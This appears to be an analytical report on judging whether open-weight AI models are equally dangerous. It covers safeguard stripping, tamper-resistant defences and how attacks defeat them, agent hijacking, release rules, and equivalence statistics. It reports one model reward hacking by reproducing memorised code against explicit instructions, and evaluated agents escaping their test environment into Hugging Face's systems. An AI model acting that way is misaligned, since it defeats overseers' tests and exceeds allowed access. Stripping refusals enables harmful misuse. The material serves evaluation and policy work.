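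### Which pairs of models become equal

The formula can be used to compare two rival models after someone has removed the refusals from both. The numbers in the table are invented, except for the rates of 94% and 8% in the first pair, which match CAISI's results for R1-0528 and the American models. The table assumes that removing refusals brings every model's willingness to 95%.

| Pair | Skill (*a*) | Willingness as released (*w*) | *E* as released | *E* once stripped |
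|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, different refusals | 0.8 / 0.8 | 94% / 8% | 0.75 / 0.06 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Different skill, equal refusals | 0.8 / 0.4 | 8% / 8% | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.38 |
| Different skill, refusals that hide it | 0.8 / 0.4 | 40% / 80% | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.38 |

In the first pair, one model looks twelve times as dangerous as the other until the safeguards are stripped, and then the difference disappears. A developer could not claim much credit for its model's refusals if a rival's equally skilled model refused nothing. In the second pair, one model scores twice as high as the other both before and after stripping, but the absolute difference grows from 0.03 to 0.38. Two models that refuse nearly everything can both seem harmless yet differ widely in dangerous capability.

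The third pair is the most likely to mislead an evaluator. The models score the same as released because the more skilled one refuses more often. An evaluator comparing those scores would call the models equally dangerous, but removing the refusals would make the more skilled one twice as dangerous as the other. Stripping safeguards makes models equal only if they are equally skilled when neither refuses.

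Real pairs are less clear-cut. On OpenAI's long-answer biology test, gpt-oss scored zero as released, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored within the margin of error of R1-0528. That looks like the first pair, although OpenAI had done more to gpt-oss than remove its refusals. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 look more like the second pair. CAISI found that Kimi K3 was better at building exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 had scored 21% in CAISI's assessment of that model. Refusals did not hinder either model on such tasks, so removing them would not close the gap.

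Evaluators can avoid the mistake in the third pair by testing each model with and without its refusals. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report both results, to show what the safeguards do and which capabilities they hold back. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models after removing the safeguards. Even CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was only a partial test of this kind. For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the filters around the American models, but it left every model's trained refusals in place and tested no stripped versions. It calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

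Two models may also remain unequal after stripping because of differences between the models themselves. If only one developer filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, removing refusals exposes that knowledge only in the other model. If removing refusals damages one model more, an attacker will prefer the other. And if one model is much harder to strip, or so unpopular that nobody publishes a stripped copy, its refusals may keep working against people who can't strip it themselves. That protection can end as soon as one capable person publishes a stripped copy.

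### Safeguards designed to resist removal

A developer could make the difference permanent by building refusals that nobody can remove with reasonable resources. Researchers have been trying to do this for several years, mostly by training a model so that later modification either fails or ruins the model.

TAR and RepNoise were two early protections that their designers presented as tamper-resistant. Qi and colleagues tested both in 2024, and Dombrowski and colleagues summarise the results as showing that they were relatively brittle. Small changes in how an attacker set up the further training could be enough to remove the protections. A defence that passes its designers' own tests may therefore work only under the settings they tried.

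*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds a similar weakness, concluding that safeguards remain vulnerable if they try to stop a model from giving harmful answers without removing the underlying knowledge. Many defences aim to stop attackers from training the refusals away, but attackers can sometimes get the answers with simpler methods that involve no training. The paper proposes a defence that reduced the success of both kinds of attack, and recommends testing any new safeguard against both.

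It has also been difficult to tell which defence is best. *TamperBench* (2026) found that earlier studies had used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It puts 21 open-weight models, some without safety training and some with extra defences, through the same nine kinds of tampering, including changes that a well-meaning user might make. A developer who says that its refusals are harder to remove than a rival's needs this kind of comparison, because differences in the tests alone could explain a gap between their separate results.

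Few such claims have been available to check. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, listed no tamper-resistant safeguards on the weights that OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had released. It was reasonable to assume that a capable attacker could remove the refusals from any of those models. That assumption could become wrong for a particular model if its developer adopted a defence that held up in independent tests.

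### Whom refusals still protect against

Refusals matter more when people use an open-weight model through a hosting company, because these users can't change the weights. The host can also close their accounts or put a filter in front of the model, such as Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released to screen text and images against written rules. Two models with very different refusals could become about equally safe behind the same filter, just as they could become equally dangerous if people removed the refusals from their own copies.

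Hosts don't have to use a filter, though, and one in a permissive country could offer a model stripped of its safeguards to anyone who pays. A company can also weaken safeguards accidentally. Dombrowski and colleagues note that further training on harmless data can weaken refusals, and that a company might then offer the altered model to customers, some of them malicious. A model that keeps its refusals after ordinary customisation is safer in this respect than one that loses them, even if a determined attacker could remove the refusals from either.

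How much this matters depends on how much misuse goes through hosted copies, which is hard to know because private copies leave no records. Refusals on a hosted copy probably do most to stop people who give up after being refused once. They do much less to stop anyone who can find a modified version, and the most capable attackers were never likely to need a host's permission. A comparison of worst cases can therefore mostly leave out refusal rates, but omitting them from an estimate of everyday misuse by people with little skill would make R1-0528 and gpt-oss look more alike than they were.

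Some safeguards protect the person using the model, who has no reason to remove them. An AI agent that reads email or documents may come across hidden instructions from an attacker, and a badly protected agent will follow them, which researchers call agent hijacking. In CAISI's 2025 comparison, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The following July, GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. When CAISI searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American models. A company choosing between R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 would get very different protection, even if other people had stripped the safeguards from their own copies.

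## How release rules define a comparable model, and what it takes to prove two models equal

Two models can be comparable for one user and not for another, so a company about to publish weights has to decide which differences count. OpenAI, Meta and the EU have each written rules for how a developer may compare a new model with existing ones. All three consider more than general benchmark scores, but they treat safeguards and modified versions differently.

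### What the rules compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches High capability in hacking or in biology and chemistry. But OpenAI may require less if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

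This clause depends on whether the rival's model has reached High or Critical in the same domain, not on general scores. A model can reach High in hacking by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. GLM-5.3 may have done this when Epoch AI had it build working attacks on Firefox. But High covers everything from a model that barely qualifies to one just short of Critical, so two High models could differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

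The condition about safeguards is easy to meet if the rival's model has open weights. Almost any filter on a hosted model gives more protection than refusals that people can strip from a downloaded one, so OpenAI could weaken its filters a lot and still meet the condition. Its judgement about overall risk would then be the only real limit. If OpenAI wanted to publish weights, the condition would be much harder to meet, because people could strip the safeguards from both models.

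A rival's release can change which safeguards OpenAI requires, but not whether OpenAI rates a model High in biology. That rating depends on how much more a model helps novices than the tools available in 2021 did. Keeping the baseline fixed prevents each release from making the next one look less dangerous.

OpenAI's testing rules also cover modified versions of a model. Evaluators should use a version that almost never refuses, and should fine-tune it if OpenAI plans to release the weights, as it did with gpt-oss. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people could get out of a model.

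The clause comes from the April 2025 version and may not last. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in hacking.

In both its *Frontier AI Framework* and the newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta identifies comparable models as a "reference class" in one of the first steps, when it can only anticipate what the new model will do. Choosing early makes it harder to pick convenient rivals afterwards, but the choice depends on predicted abilities, and those predictions can miss an unusual skill at hacking or biology.

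The earlier framework also accounted for marginal risk. According to a summary titled *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, Meta would stop developing a model only if it could not reduce the danger and the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that only matched one already available would not meet the second condition. Meta wrote in *Scaling how we build test advanced AI* that the newer framework covers open, hosted and closed releases. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* compares a more recent Meta model with model families of similar ability and with Meta's own risk thresholds.

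The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, first published in September 2025, is Meta's clearest worked example. Code World Model (CWM) is an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters. Meta compared it with three popular open-weight models, two of them from other companies, and argued that releasing it was unlikely to add much risk. The table shows the hacking results. For the last three tests, Meta gave each model ten attempts at every task and counted its best result.

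| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, hacking questions | 63.6% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 61.4% |
| Cybench puzzles solved, out of 40 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Steps completed on ten practice machines, on average | 41.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 41.9% |
| Meta's private exploit tasks solved, out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Qwen3-Coder did at least as well as CWM on all four tests, which supports Meta's conclusion better than an average over the three comparison models would. But Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, 15 times as many as CWM. A model that hacks almost as well and runs on far cheaper hardware poses different dangers, and Meta compared only test scores.

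Meta used general benchmarks only to check that it had set up the rival models properly. It did not fine-tune any models for harm, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for open weights, since one expert can publish a modified copy for everybody else. Meta accepted that fine-tuning for harm would make the evaluation more complete and said it planned to include it in future.

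The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, lets a developer skip some work, such as independent outside evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference is usually a model whose risks the developer has already assessed and accepted. The developer judges this separately for each kind of severe risk. It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight, up-to-date benchmarks relevant to that risk, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no difference in the models' design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk.

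The Code gives no numerical threshold for "negligible". It also requires the developer to know the reference model well, and a company rarely knows a rival's model that well, because published weights don't reveal what the rival filtered out of the training data. The rule therefore probably works better for comparing a new model with the company's own previous one than with a competitor's. Developers that publish their weights still have these duties, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

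Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let only selected security partners use the model, but it did not base this on a comparison with other models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of building exploits. Z.ai's announcement, which noze quoted, promised the weights two weeks after launch, so the company seems to have expected to publish them whatever the partners found. A delay can help defenders prepare even if nobody knows how the new model compares with others. But it can't show whether the release adds danger, and two weeks is not long to fix software.

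| | General scores | Dangerous skills | Safeguards | Modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Not used | Rival must be High or Critical in the same domain | OpenAI's must be more protective | OpenAI fine-tunes the model in testing if it will release the weights |
| Meta's report on CWM | Used to check the set-up | Compared test by test | Not a condition of release | Left out |
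| EU Code of Practice | Not enough on their own | Compared for each kind of risk | Known differences count | No separate comparison |
| Z.ai's delay | Not used | High scores led to the delay | Tested during the delay | Not part of the announced plan |

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

Finding no statistically significant difference between two models does not prove them equal. With few tasks, an evaluator will often miss even large differences, so a developer could make two models look equal by running fewer tasks. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if two equally good models would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If two models with true success rates of 50% and 70% each attempt 41 tasks, the evaluator will miss the difference more than half the time.

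An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator assumes that the models differ by too much, and calls them equal only if the results are strong enough to reject that assumption. OpenAI has applied similar logic to its own thresholds. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a summary of its safety practices for regulators, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did.

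The evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference in success rates at which two models still count as equivalent. The evaluator then tests the models and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between their success rates. The models pass if the whole interval lies within the margin in either direction. Two models whose true success rates differ by the full margin have at most a 5% chance of passing.

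Passing also takes enough tasks. If each model attempts its own *n* independent tasks, both have the same true success rate *p*, and the margin is Δ, then an 80% chance of passing requires about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ².

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and the 1.282 from the 80% chance of passing. For success rates near 50%, the formula simplifies to

*n* = 4.28 / Δ².

To show that two models are within 5 percentage points of each other, an evaluator needs 4.28 / 0.05², or about 1,700, tasks per model. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, and with 41 tasks per model the smallest margin an evaluator can show is about 32 points. At that margin, a model that succeeds 34% of the time and one that succeeds 66% would count as equal.

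A developer who wants to release a model has a slightly easier job, because it only needs to show that the new model is not much better than the rival at doing harm. Only one side of the margin matters, so the number of tasks falls to 3.09 / Δ².

Giving both models the same tasks helps more. When both succeed or both fail on a task, that task shows no difference between them, so the uncertainty comes only from the tasks on which they disagree. If *d* is the share of tasks that exactly one model solves, the evaluator needs about

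*n* = 8.56*d* / Δ².

Two unrelated models with 50% success rates would disagree on half the tasks, which gives the earlier figure of 4.28 / Δ². Similar models disagree less often, so fewer tasks are needed to compare them. The table shows the reduction if they disagree on a fifth of the tasks.

| Margin | Different tasks, equal in both directions | Different tasks, new model not much better | Same tasks, models disagree on 20% |
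|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 107 | 77 | 43 |
| 10 points | 428 | 309 | 171 |
| 5 points | 1,713 | 1,237 | 685 |

Most evaluators already give both models the same tasks, but they usually publish only the averages, so outsiders can't do this calculation. If evaluators published the result of every task, outsiders could also see whether an attacker gains by using both models together.

On Meta's Cybench test, CWM and Qwen3-Coder each solved 10 of the 40 puzzles. If the results are treated as coming from separate sets of tasks, they are compatible with CWM being up to 16 percentage points better or worse than Qwen3-Coder. That range would be narrower if the models solved mostly the same puzzles. Meta was right that CWM showed no sign of being more dangerous, but a test this small could not have ruled out a substantial difference.

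A large test can support a much tighter claim, though only about the skill it measures. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks. Z.ai's model card lists scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's closed model. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 points in Anthropic's favour to 2.9 in Z.ai's, so the two models would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. But on ExploitBench, their scores differ by more than 23 points.

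### Rare successes

A margin in percentage points works badly when success is rare. Models that succeed on 6% and 1% of attempts are only 5 points apart, but the first produces six times as many successful attacks for the same money. For dangerous tasks that models seldom complete, a ratio is a better margin. Drug regulators use ratios to compare generic medicines with the originals. The confidence interval for how much of the generic drug reaches the blood generally has to lie between 80% and 125% of the original's figure.

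By that standard, Anthropic's comparison doesn't show that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are equal at building exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, GLM-5.3's true success rate could be anywhere from about a third lower than Mythos Preview's to a fifth higher. There are too few successes to tell whether the models are equal or Mythos Preview is better.

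A score of zero is even easier to misread. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench flaws. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 41 about 5% of the time (0.93^41 ≈ 0.05). The result therefore rules out a rate much above 7%, but an attacker who tried a hundred similar flaws might still get several working exploits. Ruling out a rate above 1% by the same standard would take about 300 straight failures. All four models in Meta's comparison failed to take over any of the ten practice machines, so each could still have a true rate of up to 26%.

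Repeating the same tasks is only a partial solution. Ten attempts at each of 41 flaws would show how reliably a model exploits those flaws, but not how well it would exploit flaws in other software. A developer who claims that two models are equal in hacking, biology and chemistry also needs them to pass all three equivalence tests. If two models really are equal and have an independent 80% chance of passing each test, they will pass all three only about half the time. A bigger test in each domain would raise that chance but cost more to run.

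### How scores move with the set-up

These calculations account only for chance. Scores also depend on how the evaluator runs the test, and the effect can be as large as the margin. CAISI's assessment of 8 July 2026 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. The joint UK AISI and CAISI report of 23 July gave the same model 24%. The weights had not changed, and the institutes did not explain the difference, part of which could be chance.

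Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint report, 8 points above GLM-5.2's score in the same report and 10.6 points above GLM-5.2's score in the earlier one. With a margin of 10 points, and going by published averages alone, the two models are comparable if we use GLM-5.2's score from the joint report but not if we use the earlier one. The fair comparison is between scores from the same report, but even then, proving equality within 10 points would take far more than 41 flaws.

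Prompts also affect scores. Leaving out Z.ai's instruction on answer format lowered GLM-5.2's maths scores by 5 to 10%. With the instruction, GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by only one or two points on two of the three maths tests and scored one point lower on the third. An evaluator who left the instruction out for GLM-5.2 alone would probably have reported that V4 Pro was clearly better.

When comparing how dangerous two models are, it seems better to test each with settings chosen for it than to use identical settings for both, because attackers will use whatever settings work best. Identical settings may also suit one model better than the other, even though they look fairer. Meta used the settings that developers recommended and tried several prompts for each kind of test. For the hacking tests, it also changed Llama 4 Maverick's settings so that the model would vary its approach between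 attempts.

A harness that doesn't suit a model can hide most of its ability. In the Japanese AI Safety Institute's test, GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score rose from 0.61 to 8.34 out of 16 after three changes to make the harness suit the model. One check is to reproduce a known result first. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the same one Z.ai serves to its customers, and checked that it could match Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and a maths test. This would catch a badly installed model but might miss a problem that appears only during long tasks, such as a harness that hides the model's earlier reasoning.

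Any limit on a test favours some models. On PortBench and its hacking puzzles, CAISI gave each model a million "weighted" tokens, counting the text a model wrote in full and the text it read for much less. A wordy model uses up such a budget sooner. On Z.ai's own coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 wrote about 75,000 tokens per task and Claude Opus 4.8 about 120,000, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A time limit, as on ExploitGym, favours models that run on fast servers. Z.ai set no time limit on CyberGym. A limit in dollars favours cheap models. Since an attacker mostly cares about cost, a dollar limit is probably best for comparing danger, though prices change.

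Refusals can distort a capability test even when they aren't explicit, because a scoring program records them as a lack of skill. In Meta's Cybench runs, gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice on how to solve a puzzle without carrying out the steps. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* calls these "soft refusals" and suggests that they may help explain why gpt-oss solved none of the eight hardest puzzles, while the other models solved one each.

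The effect on a release decision depends on which model refuses. If the rival refuses, its score is too low and the new model looks more dangerous by comparison than it is, so the developer errs on the side of caution. If the new model refuses, the developer may release a model much more capable than the test suggested. Removing the refusals from both models would avoid the problem, and anyone can do this with open-weight models. CAISI did not do this when it tested GLM-5.2.

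### Models that break the rules of a test

Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 also raised the possibility of cheating. The model had often drawn on remembered code when it looked for planted flaws, but those tests did not forbid this. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory. Pogorelec reports that it repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers.

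Irregular regarded this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by breaking or avoiding the rules of the task. Z.ai had studied the problem and tried to prevent it during GLM-5.3's training, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Irregular warned that evaluators who check only whether an answer is correct could misjudge what a model can do.

Suppose two models find the same number of planted flaws, one by analysing the code and the other by remembering the original version. The first is probably much more dangerous to software that neither has seen, despite the equal scores. Disqualifying every run that broke the rules would lower the second model's score, but it wouldn't show how many flaws that model could have found by analysing the code. A better test would use new code that neither model could have memorized.

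Breaking the rules can also be evidence of danger. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their ExploitGym environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A scorer who counted only solved tasks would have missed the most alarming thing the agents did. Two models with equal scores could differ greatly in how readily they go beyond what their users ask. That difference matters to a company giving an agent access to its network, though it may not matter to a criminal.

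In practice, evaluators can address this by reading the records of what the models did, or at least a sample of them. The Japanese institute found its harness problem this way, and Irregular found the memorized code with the help of an AI agent that reviewed the records. Reading records takes time. Evaluators can also disagree about what counts as cheating, so they need to write down the rules before they see the scores.

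### The least evidence that would justify calling two models comparable

To convince someone who thinks general scores are a good enough guide, one team should run both models on the same general tests, with settings that suit each model. The tests should be hard enough that neither model scores close to the maximum, and at least one should use unpublished questions. The team should set in advance the largest score difference that still counts as equal, then run enough tasks to show that the models differ by less than that. For a margin of 5 points, this takes roughly 700 shared tasks if one model succeeds where the other fails on a fifth of them.

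Even that would only prove that the models have equal general ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both score 60 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis bases on nine evaluations. Yet GLM-5.3 solves almost twice as many ExploitGym tasks as Kimi K3, according to Z.ai's figures. To infer equal danger from equal general ability, a developer would also need evidence that earlier pairs of models with equal general scores, released at about the same time, usually had equal dangerous skills.

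A direct comparison requires an equivalence test in each dangerous domain. The new model should be compared with the best model people can already download for that domain. In hacking, the tests should cover building exploits and at least one long attack. In biology, they should cover troubleshooting as well as knowledge, with enough questions to make the equivalence margin meaningful. The evaluator would need to handle refusals, check the records for cheating and failed submissions, and publish the result for each task.

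Current tests could support only part of this. With ExploitGym's 869 tasks, evaluators could show that two models that each solve about 10% of them have success rates within a factor of about 1.5, which is a rough but useful result. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would fail that test because they differ by a factor of 1.9. The harder biology tests have between 96 and 200 text questions, too few to show equality within 5 points unless the models agree on nearly every question. Evaluators could make better use of these tests by checking whether a new model is much better than its rival, which takes less data.

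To compare the most dangerous versions somebody could build, evaluators should modify both models with the same budget, the same kinds of training and equally good harnesses. They should then check that scores have stopped rising and compare the results with an equivalence test. They should also repeat the training, since a single run can go unusually well or badly and extra test questions won't reveal that. At a minimum, evaluators should remove the refusals from both models and test them again, which cost Anthropic about $4,400 for GLM-5.3.

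A developer that can afford to train only its own model can train it seriously for harm and then compare it with a rival's model as released. If the developer's model is still no better at harmful tasks, it is very likely no more dangerous than what somebody could build from the rival, because training the rival could only widen the gap. The developer would have to show that its own training was good enough and leave a margin for chance. This would not show that the two models are equal, since the rival could be far more dangerous once somebody had trained it too.
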